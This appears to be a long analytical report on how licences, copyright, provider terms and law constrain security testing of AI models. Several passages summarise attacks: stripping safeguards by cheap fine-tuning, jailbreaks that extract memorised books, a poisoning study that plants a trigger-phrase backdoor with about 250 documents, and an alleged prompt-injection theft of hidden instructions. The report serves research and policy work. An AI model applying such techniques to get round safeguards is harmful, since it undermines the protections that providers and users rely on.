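Permissive licences have conditions too, and people neglect them even more often. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt and colleagues followed 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application, covering 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. They found that 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text their licences required. When a model did have the proper notices, only 5.75% of applications kept them.

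The first finding is more serious for security testing because it concerns restrictions on what people may do. A missing copyright notice is a breach, but it is usually easy to fix, and few owners would sue a researcher over it. Both studies looked only at public projects. Companies that sell commercial products may check their licences more carefully, or they may make the same mistakes and hide them better.

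### What the EU counts as open source

In the European Union, a model's licence also affects how much its developer must disclose. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts developers from preparing this documentation if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, change and share it, and if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

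The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it:

- limits use to research or non-commercial purposes
- forbids people to share the model
- restricts use above a certain number of users
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A requirement to credit the developer is acceptable. By these tests, MIT and Apache 2.0 qualify, while Mistral's Research License clearly does not. Llama 4 fails because of its user threshold. Kimi K3, Ergo and Mistral Large 4 probably fail too, because some hosting companies need a separate agreement. Willison noted that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and not "open source".

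The guidelines allow some proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas of serious risk, but they probably do not allow a general ban on weakening safeguards. Such a ban limits how people may change the model regardless of what they use it for, and the freedom to change it is one of the freedoms the exemption requires. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to leave out this ban, which is the clause that most obstructs testers.

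This reason may matter little for the largest models, because the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic (Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 of NVIDIA's advanced chips for about two months, which could well put it above that threshold (Franzen, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, 2026). If so, Mistral would have to provide the full documentation under any licence.

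Testers who fine-tune a model rarely take on a developer's duties, because under the guidelines only a significant modification makes someone the provider of a new model. Gomes criticises this rule because removing safeguards takes far less computing power than the threshold for a significant modification. The rule leaves a gap in the regulation of people who publish unsafe versions, though it also spares researchers a lot of paperwork.

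### Do open weights help testers or attackers more?

The freedom to run, change and keep a model in private helps testers and attackers alike. The disagreement is about which group gains more.

Mistral presents Large 4 as a model for defenders. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, confirm and repair flaws in software, Mistral reports a score of 51%, against 57% for the best open-weight model in its comparison. It also quotes the consultancy Booz Allen, which tested the model on source code and found that it detected about as many vulnerabilities as other leading cyber models. Booz Allen valued being able to customise the model and run it where clients' data had to stay. Keeping data in place is hard with a hosted model, since a bank or defence ministry may not be allowed to send its code to an outside company. Mistral chose this endorsement, however,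 and the quotation gives no figures.

Open weights can also help people test safeguards. Mistral left some of its earlier models untuned for safety so that users could "test and refine moderation" for their own purposes. Such models are useful to people designing filters, who need a model that will produce the material the filter should catch, but they are equally useful to people who want the material itself.

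Testers can't check everything with a model's weights alone. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, criticised Mistral for releasing Large 3 without documenting its training data, and argued that this makes "true performance evaluation and compliance testing" impossible. Security testing is still possible, because a tester can attack the model and measure what happens. The criticism is stronger when a tester needs to know whether a model solved a security problem or had seen the answer during training, which is hard to tell without the data.

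The main argument against releasing weights is that people can remove the safeguards too easily. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that people can do this within minutes. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure is for the model as released, so it is evidence of protection against casual misuse but not against an attacker who alters the model.

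Mistral also acknowledged that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and said that it would strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. KIberblick pointed out that people who run the weights themselves get such improvements only if they install a new version. Defenders have a reason to do so, but attackers can keep using the old version with its weaker safeguards.

Gomes replies that withholding weights does not solve the problem, because hosted models have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them. In 2024, Qi and colleagues compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, through the company's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. A hosted model can therefore be as fragile as a downloadable one, but the risks may still differ because a provider can examine the training examples, refuse the job or shut down the altered model.

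Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards channels that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled NVIDIA chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade rules, but chips can be smuggled and public chatbots are easy to access, whereas an attacker can't easily obtain weights that a developer never released. The argument is stronger against a restriction by one country if developers elsewhere continue to publish similar models.

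The answer therefore depends, as it does for restrictions on hosted models, on how the new model compares with those already available. Releasing a model that is much better at hacking would give attackers a capability that nobody could take back. Open models still trail the best hosted ones in cybersecurity, so most releases so far have probably given attackers little that was new, but a developer has to know how strong its model is before publishing it.

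That makes testing before release more important for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Mistral first offered Large 4 through its API and, as Franzen reported, planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights. The precaution was sensible but flawed, because Mistral kept training the model during those weeks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model can work through a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%, so anyone who tested only the first preview tested a noticeably weaker model than the one the public received.

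### Chinese models and US federal contracts

Even the most permissive licence gives only the owner's permission, and a government may still restrict the model's use. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which they called a security risk. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

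The recommendation is not law. If the government adopted it, a security firm with federal clients might have to stop using a Chinese model to find flaws in software or to grade other models' answers, even if the model's MIT licence allowed those uses. A ban on using Chinese models in federal work could also stop contractors from testing them for hidden weaknesses, unless it made an exception. The government would still want to know about those weaknesses because so many private companies use the models.

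## Licences on training data

Developers train AI models on text, code and pictures that mostly belong to other people. If the licence conditions on this data carry over to the model, a tester who downloads the weights might need permission from owners the developer never asked. Disputes over data also give developers a reason to keep their training data secret, which stops outsiders from inspecting it.

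### What each licence asks of a developer

People who publish data or code usually get copyright in it automatically, so a developer needs a legal basis for reusing it, as *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) explains. Many owners give permission in advance through standard licences, such as those from the non-profit Creative Commons (CC).

| Type | Example | What it asks of someone who trains a model |
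|---|---|---|
| Public domain | CC0, or a work whose copyright has expired | Nothing |
| Attribution | CC BY | Credit the creators when sharing their material |
| Share-alike, or copyleft | CC BY-SA for text, the GPL for code | Put any adaptation they share under the same licence |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Avoid commercial use, which probably rules out training a model for sale |
| No derivatives | CC BY-ND | Share no adapted versions |
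| Negotiated deal | A contract with a picture library | Whatever the contract says, usually payment and a limit to named uses |

Most Creative Commons licences let people copy, share and adapt a work. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) argues that this permission covers every stage from compiling a dataset to deploying the model, unless another condition prevents it.

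Those other conditions are awkward to apply to a model. A model's developer might have to credit millions of authors. Creative Commons accepts credit given in any reasonable manner, so a published list of sources might be enough, but a developer that keeps its sources secret can't publish one. Share-alike and no-derivatives conditions raise a harder problem, because they apply only if the model or its output counts as an adaptation of the data.

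Negotiated deals can avoid these doubts by naming the permitted uses, but Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that specific training licences covered only a small fraction of the data in use. A deal may also cover less than its publicity suggests. Getty Images, a picture library, announced an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026. *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes it as a display agreement, which would not by itself permit training on the pictures.

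### Do the conditions carry over to the model?

If the law lets a developer train on a work without permission, the developer can usually ignore a share-alike or non-commercial condition in the work's licence, unless it accepted that condition in a contract.

In the United States, whether developers need a licence to train on copyrighted works depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites two 2025 rulings that training was fair use, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. The judge in Meta's case stressed that the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Another court ruled against Ross Intelligence, mainly because it had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing product. A developer's fair use defence may therefore be weaker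 if its model replaces the works it was trained on.

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material. It lets people copy works they can lawfully access, unless the copyright owner has opted out. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) argues that the exception does not cover training generative models, because this differs fundamentally from data mining.

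An adviser to the EU's highest court has since taken the opposite view. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concerns a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He answered them anyway, but warned that some of the answers were provisional. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he thinks the exception usually covers training, provided the developer does not take material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The opinion does not bind the court, but the court often follows such advice.

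Even if a developer needed a licence for training, the model would not necessarily inherit the licence's conditions. Some American authors and artists have argued that a model is a derivative work, the US legal term for an adaptation, simply because it was trained on their work. Lemley and Cooper report that US courts have generally rejected this argument. The better argument for the copyright owners is that a model may contain copies of particular works.

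### Memorised text

Training can encode some passages in a model's weights so strongly that the model can later reproduce them. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call recovering the passages from the model extraction.

How much text a model memorises varies greatly from work to work. Lemley and Cooper describe experiments in which a Llama model had memorised text from the first Harry Potter book. The same procedure failed to extract Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained Llama on it. Estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, but each depends on the model, data and extraction method. Some passages appear in the output only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, so a tester who tries a prompt a few times can easily miss them.

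If a court decides that a model contains a copy of a book, making another copy of the model also copies the book. Lemley and Cooper give the example of downloading an open-weight model to a company server, which could infringe copyright even if nobody asks the model for the text. Fair use might still excuse the copying. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy only where the text is straightforward to extract.

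*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that extracting a text from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. It compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the scan holds information about the picture but a separate process has to produce the image. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate process, because the model itself generates the text, and that good experiments rule out the prompt as its source. Their reply is convincing about where the text comes from, but it doesn't settle whether the law should call the encoded information a copy, a question they also regard as uncertain.

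The functional approach would make security testers' results important evidence in copyright cases. Lemley and Cooper cite a study in which researchers extracted copyrighted books from four hosted models. The researchers used jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did not need them for Grok 3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A court might well treat that difference as relevant, but a tester who tries to measure it could breach the provider's ban on jailbreaking.

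### The rulings in Munich and London

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled largely against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that the case concerned lyrics by nine well-known German authors, which GEMA said ChatGPT reproduced mostly word for word after simple requests. The court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that memorising them counted as reproduction, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The court also held that the copyright exception for text and data mining does not cover memorisation, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports.

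The court's reasoning could also apply to a German laboratory that stores an open-weight model containing memorised lyrics. But the ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). In July 2026 GEMA also won most of a case against the music-generation company Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *KI-Urteil* (2026) notes that this ruling was not final either.

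The High Court in London reached a different result a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the judge accepted that an intangible model could be an "article" under the relevant law, but found that the weights encoded learned patterns and never stored the pictures' visual information.

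Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 and took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work. If the court agreed, its decision would reach further than the Munich ruling, because a model that had memorised nothing could still be an infringing copy. A British security firm that downloaded such a model's weights for its work might then have reason to worry about copyright liability, although Getty sued the developer, not the model's users.

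The two courts applied different laws to different facts. Popular lyrics are short and appear on many websites, and repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely. Together the rulings suggest that conditions on training data do not extend to a whole model just because it learned from the data, but that owners may have a claim over works the model can readily reproduce. For a tester, most downloads therefore carry a modest risk that is hard to measure, because no one can test a model against every work it might have memorised.

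### A proposal to pass on open-source duties

Programmers who publish code under share-alike terms complain that companies train on their code and then sell models whose data and design remain secret. *Хватит халявы* (Antipov, 2026), an article published on the Russian security site SecurityLab on 18 June, describes a proposed remedy, the Contextual Copyleft AI licence. A developer that trained a model on code under this licence would have to disclose the model's architecture and training data.

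The idea of contextual copyleft was almost a year old when it received press coverage in June 2026. Shanklin, Hine and colleagues posted a preprint, *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, on 17 July 2025, and their journal article, *The case for contextual copyleft*, followed on 4 February 2026. The article sets out the licence and assesses whether it would be lawful and desirable. The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* traces the June coverage to this article and a Yale News report of 15 June.

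Like the older licences, the proposal depends on whether training is fair use. Antipov explains that if it is, owners will find it harder to impose extra duties on developers. The 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta therefore weaken the proposal in the United States. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) adds the practical objection that capable AI systems can rewrite code to do the same job without carrying the original licence. It proposes requiring developers to provide everything needed to rebuild a model bit for bit.

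Either proposal would help testers who want to inspect training data. But a developer that had also licensed a newspaper's archive could not publish the archive just because a programmer's licence required it. It would probably leave the programmer's code out of the training data instead. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that open AI models carry greater risks of misuse than ordinary software, and want regulation to accompany the licence.

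### Missing and mistaken labels

Developers who want to comply with data licences often cannot tell which ones apply. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets. They found that on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%.

A correctly labelled dataset can also contain material with restrictions that the label doesn't show. The group's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. As with applications built on models, a permissive label on a dataset does not remove conditions set by the owners of the material in it.

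More recent work suggests that labelling is still poor. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found 765 different licence labels on datasets, models and software on Hugging Face and GitHub, of which 495 matched no licence in the researchers' classification. Some of these labels may be very rare, so the figures don't show what share of datasets is mislabelled. The missing licence texts reported in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* are stronger evidence, because that study counted datasets.

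### Why developers withhold data, and what testers lose

OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. The risk of lawsuits is another reason to withhold such details. In February 2023, Meta listed the datasets used to train its first Llama model, including a collection of pirated books called Books3. Kadrey and other authors cited this when they sued Meta that July. Later the same month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The dates are too close to show that the lawsuit caused the change, but other developers could see that disclosure might expose them to lawsuits. By mid-2026, Lemley and Cooper had counted more than a hundred pending US copyright cases over generative AI, most of them about training.

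Secrecy about training data also makes data licences harder to enforce. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) suggests adding a "no train" condition to Creative Commons licences, but says enforcement is uncertain when datasets are not public. The Hungarian publisher in the Google case, for example, could not show that its articles had been used in training. A developer that publishes its data gives owners the evidence they need to sue, so it can be worse off than one that used the same material without disclosing it.

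Security testers also lose evidence when developers withhold training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that planting about 250 documents in training data was enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more data. A tester who noticed the strange behaviour could search the data for the trigger, but only with access to the data. Without that clue, few testers could find 250 bad documents among billions, even with full access.

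The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so testers can search it. The institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the data that match a model's answer word for word. If OLMo outputs a person's phone number, a tester can check whether the number came from the training data and which document contained it. A tester who gets the same answer from a model with unpublished training data can't easily tell whether the model memorised the number or made it up.

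LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion image links and captions, is a clear example of open data allowing a serious flaw to be found. Stability AI used part of it to train Stable Diffusion. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared the dataset with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images and used software to look for similar material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

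LAION could not recall copies that people had already downloaded or undo the training of existing models, and the public list may have helped some people find illegal images. Even so, an outsider could not have done this audit on a secret dataset. A company that had collected the same images privately might have found them itself, but the public would have had to rely on its account.

### What the EU's summary reveals

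Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers must give the kinds of data they used, the names of large public datasets and the main websites they scraped. Large companies must list the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content taken. Developers must also say whether they used customers' data or AI-generated material, and describe how they removed illegal content.

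The summary does not include the data or a list of individual works. A developer has to disclose that it licensed material from publishers, but not the terms. A newspaper might learn that a developer scraped its website, but not which articles the developer kept. The summary is even less help to a tester looking for poisoned documents, because an attacker can plant them on obscure sites outside the top 10%.

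The summary is most useful when it names a public dataset that outsiders can examine. A developer that trained on LAION-5B would have to name it, and a researcher could then repeat Thiel's search. If the developer had scraped the same images directly from the web, the summary would list only domains.

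## Licences on test data and model outputs

Testers also need data of their own, such as known attacks, questions that probe for dangerous knowledge, and examples of safe and unsafe answers. Much of this material comes with restrictions, and so do the answers a hosted model gives during a test.

### Benchmarks, private tests and real conversations

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Many benchmarks are free to download, but their licences restrict some uses. BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled as harmful or harmless, has a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. A security firm may need the owners' permission to use it in paid work, as with models licensed only for research.

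Other benchmarks come with a request not to train on them, because a model that has seen the answers will score too well. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, asks people not to post examples online. It also includes a "canary", an unusual string of characters that developers can search for in their training data, but developers can ignore both measures.

Keeping questions private gives better protection. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, published 2,500 questions and held others back to check whether models had merely learned the public ones. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and the owner may not be independent. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Testing a hosted model also means sending the questions to its provider,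 so they stay private only if the provider doesn't keep or reuse them.

Some test data is dangerous in itself. Sensitive material was removed from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, before its publication in 2024. The remaining questions test knowledge related to the most dangerous kind, so a high score is a warning sign but not proof that a model could help someone build a weapon.

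Records of real conversations are useful because they contain attacks that testers might not think of. They can also contain names, health details and passwords, so privacy law and the terms that users accepted may limit their use. LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, holds a million conversations between the public and 25 models. Its licence forbids identifying the users or passing the data on, and allows the owners to demand that every copy be deleted. A tester who finds a new kind of attack in it may therefore be unable to publish the conversations that show it.

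### EMBER, a malware dataset without the malware

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes a dataset of 1.1 million Windows files for training and testing programs that detect malware. The training set has 300,000 each of malicious, harmless and unlabelled files, and the test set has 100,000 each of malicious and harmless files.

For each file, the dataset gives a label, the month it appeared, a hash (a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents) and eight groups of features, but not the file itself. The features include the file's size, the system functions it uses and how often each byte value occurs.

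The main legal obstacle was the harmless software, because copyright often prevents people from sharing ordinary commercial programs. Malware circulates freely on sharing sites, and its authors are unlikely to sue. Researchers can buy access to both kinds through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products, but its terms forbid them to pass the files on. VirusTotal also restricts publication of the antivirus companies' verdicts, which researchers use as labels because checking files by hand is slow. Anderson and Roth also worried that people outside the security field might download live malware without knowing how to isolate it.

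Publishing features solved these problems but limited what testers can do. Anderson and Roth found that their own detector did better than MalConv, which learns features directly from a file's raw bytes. Someone who has only the EMBER dataset can't repeat that comparison, because MalConv needs the original files.

Having only the features also makes it harder to test whether an attacker could evade a detector. An attacker alters a malicious file until the detector passes it, while making sure that the file still works. A tester with only the features can change the numbers but can't tell whether a working program could have them. The tester also can't run a file to check a doubtful label. Anderson and Roth reduced the number of doubtful labels by labelling files as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus companies had flagged them, but they acknowledge that this made the dataset relatively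 easy to classify.

Testers can get around some of these limits by using the hashes to find the originals on VirusTotal. But large-scale access requires a paid subscription, so a well-funded company can run tests that a student can't afford.

Seven years later, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) faced the same restrictions with *EMBER2024*, a much larger successor covering more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs. They could not release the original files, but they published code that lets anyone with a VirusTotal access key download them.

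EMBER2024 also includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. On ordinary test files, Joyce and colleagues' detector caught 94% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. They also gave it a score that combines how much malware a detector finds with how often its alarms are right, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.90 on malware families absent from its training data, but only 0.57 on the files that antivirus products had missed. Testers would learn most from examining those evasive files, but they need VirusTotal access to do so.

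Testing a malware detector requires harmless files as well as actual malware. Joyce and colleagues mention SOREL-20M, whose creators released disarmed copies of malicious programs, and VirusShare, which offers more than 41 million malicious files but no harmless ones. Without harmless files, a tester can measure how much malware a detector catches but not how often it raises a false alarm, so a detector that flagged every file would get a perfect score.

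EMBER's open-source code helps testers who can collect their own files. *RawMal-TF* (2025), which presents a dataset of raw malware, used the code to calculate features for newly gathered files. EMBER also remains a common reference point, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a detector trained on EMBER's 2018 edition.

### Can a tester train a detector on a model's answers?

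Testers who want to train an attack detector often use a hosted model to produce or label the examples. Rules against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may restrict this. In the simplest form of distillation, a developer saves a strong model's answers to many prompts and trains a weaker model to give similar ones.

Distillation can be cheap. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. They used them to train one of Meta's first Llama models into Alpaca, a chatbot that followed instructions similarly to the OpenAI model. They limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using outputs to develop competing models.

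Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* sets out the developers' case. Anthropic shares OpenAI's concern that distilled models may lack the original's safeguards, and adds that it can't monitor how people use these models. It also objects to customers using its investment to build direct competitors. These are good arguments against training an unauthorised rival chatbot but poor ones against training an attack detector, which only estimates whether a prompt is an attack. A detector can't write malware, so it doesn't need Claude's safeguards against writing it.

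Anthropic appears to accept this distinction, but its guidance is contradictory. It allows customers to train models that don't compete with its own, including tools that categorise content or detect anomalies, and an attack detector could be either. But it also forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models". A common way to build a detector is to have a model like Claude label thousands of prompts as attacks or harmless, then use those labels as training targets, which the detector learns to reproduce.

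A tester could reduce the risk by having people do the labelling. For example, the tester could train a detector for unsafe answers on Claude's answers, with human judgements as the targets. Even then, Anthropic's usage policy bans training any model on outputs without authorisation, so the tester should get written permission. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, a contract for schools, are narrower and mention only competing models.

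OpenAI has addressed detectors more directly. One version of its *Business terms* let customers train classifiers, which sort data into categories, provided they didn't distribute or sell them to third parties. Under those terms, a company could protect its own chatbot with a detector but couldn't publish the detector for others to test. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement bans competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". The current usage policy is aimed at substitutes for OpenAI's models, so it probably allows an in-house detector. It is less clear whether the policy allows a public one, because OpenAI offers its own tool for detecting harmful content.

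The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* similarly forbids using the service to develop models that compete with it. A small attack detector would not ordinarily compete with Gemini, but a general-purpose model that a security company sells for analysing threats might.

The developers' case is stronger when a tester publishes the data behind a detector. Thousands of full answers from a leading model could help a rival distil it, even if the tester collected them for another purpose. Publishing only the prompts and human labels would avoid most of this risk, and would often be enough for others to rebuild a detector that checks prompts. To rebuild a detector that checks answers, they would need the answers.

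### Providers' logs and clients' secrets

Many business customers use hosted models with zero data retention, which means the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI, for example, makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps so that it can review and report them.

Providers have begun to limit zero data retention for their most capable models because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a jailbreak that uses hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy describes a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks about remote access in another conversation.

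A penetration tester, who breaks into a client's systems with permission to look for weaknesses, might ask the same questions. Programmes that vet their users relax some safeguards for such testers, which makes logs more important as a check on misuse. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* warned in April 2026 that the company's more permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses", including zero data retention.

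Anthropic went further on 9 June and began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. Its staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems have flagged. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic may keep flagged material for longer.

Business customers objected. According to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. In August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

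Anthropic later made an exception that temporarily lets eligible customers use Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. It plans to replace this arrangement with one that stores the logs in cloud storage the customer controls. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default.

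The exception is less useful to firms that test for clients. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form from April 2026, barred organisations with zero data retention from the company's vetted programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now admits such organisations if they have an exemption, but lets them work without logs only for internal use. A bank's own security team may therefore be able to test the bank's software without leaving a record at Anthropic, while a firm hired to do the same work can't.

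That firm has usually signed a confidentiality agreement. Dradis' *Shadow AI in Pentesting* points out that a tester who pastes findings into ChatGPT sends them to a company the client never approved, which may keep them for longer than the agreement allows. Dradis has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software to testers, but the conflict with the agreement is real. A log of the test might describe weaknesses that the client hasn't fixed yet, and anyone who stole it could exploit them.

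Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, a body that accredits security firms, reports that 69% of penetration-testing providers already use AI and 85% expect clients to demand more openness about it. According to the testing firm Packetlabs, CREST's new standard requires firms to control how AI tools store and process client data, and in which countries. This requirement doesn't by itself rule out keeping logs. Volkis' *AI usage guidelines*, the staff rules of an Australian testing firm, set a 90-day retention period for its Claude subscription.

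A firm can ask the client to accept that the provider logs the data, or it can remove identifying details before using the model. Removing them works well enough for a written report but not for a review of secret source code, where the code is what the client wants to protect. The firm could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model may miss flaws a stronger hosted model would find.

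OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without reading customers' data. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests. The data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI now requires this system for projects that use its GPT-6 Cyber model with zero data retention.

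This is a better compromise for confidential work, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. If the system flags an authorised test as an attack, OpenAI can't read the conversation to see what happened. A customer who appeals can share the relevant material, so a testing firm may have to choose between revealing a client's secrets and losing its access.

### Repeating other people's tests

Restrictions on data and outputs also make results difficult for later researchers to check. Anderson and Roth describe PE-Miner, an early malware detector designed to catch more than 99% of malicious files with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Its creators never published their harmless files, and a confidentiality agreement covered some of the features. Many papers cited PE-Miner, but Anderson and Roth found that the missing data had prevented any real comparison with the detector.

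Adobe released a malware detector but not the roughly 116,000 files used to train it. Anderson and Roth could still test it on EMBER, a shared test set, where it missed much of the malware and produced an extremely high rate of false alarms. One suggested reason is that most of the harmless training files were part of Windows, so the detector had learned to recognise Windows components instead of harmless software in general. Confirming this would require Adobe's training files.

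EMBER's partial release has been much more useful to researchers. By 2025, papers from more than 350 institutions had cited it over 600 times, according to Joyce and colleagues. About 18% of a sample of those papers concerned attacks on machine-learning security tools. Citations don't prove that anyone reproduced a result, but they suggest that releasing features and code is far more useful than publishing only an accuracy figure.

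Even so, features become outdated. EMBER's original code depends on old versions of other software that are now difficult to install. Joyce and colleagues rewrote the code and added new features, increasing the list of numbers that describes each file from 2,381 to 2,568. A detector built for the old list can't work with the new one without changes. Researchers with the original files can recalculate the features, but those with only the 2018 dataset must first get the files from VirusTotal.

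The hashes at least let them confirm that they have the right ones. Testers who can't share other data can also publish a hash of each private question or confidential file, so that anyone later allowed to see it can check that it hasn't changed.

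## What the law forbids testers, and how developers can grant permission

A tester who breaks a provider's terms usually risks losing an account. The tester faces more serious consequences only if someone can bring a legal claim. In the United States, four bodies of law matter most for such claims: contract law, copyright, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is the main federal anti-hacking law, and section 1201 of the copyright statute, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

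A company can sue under several of these laws at once. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used false credentials and prompt injection to obtain the hidden instructions behind OpenEvidence's product. OpenEvidence brought claims under contract law, the CFAA and section 1201, as well as trade-secret law. Pathway was a competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a good-faith tester, but testers use the same techniques.

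The table gives the likely position in the United States for a tester who has no special permission.

| Act | Contract | Copyright | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a hosted model from the tester's own account | Breach if the terms forbid it | Unlikely to matter | Probably lawful | Not covered, in the Copyright Office's view |
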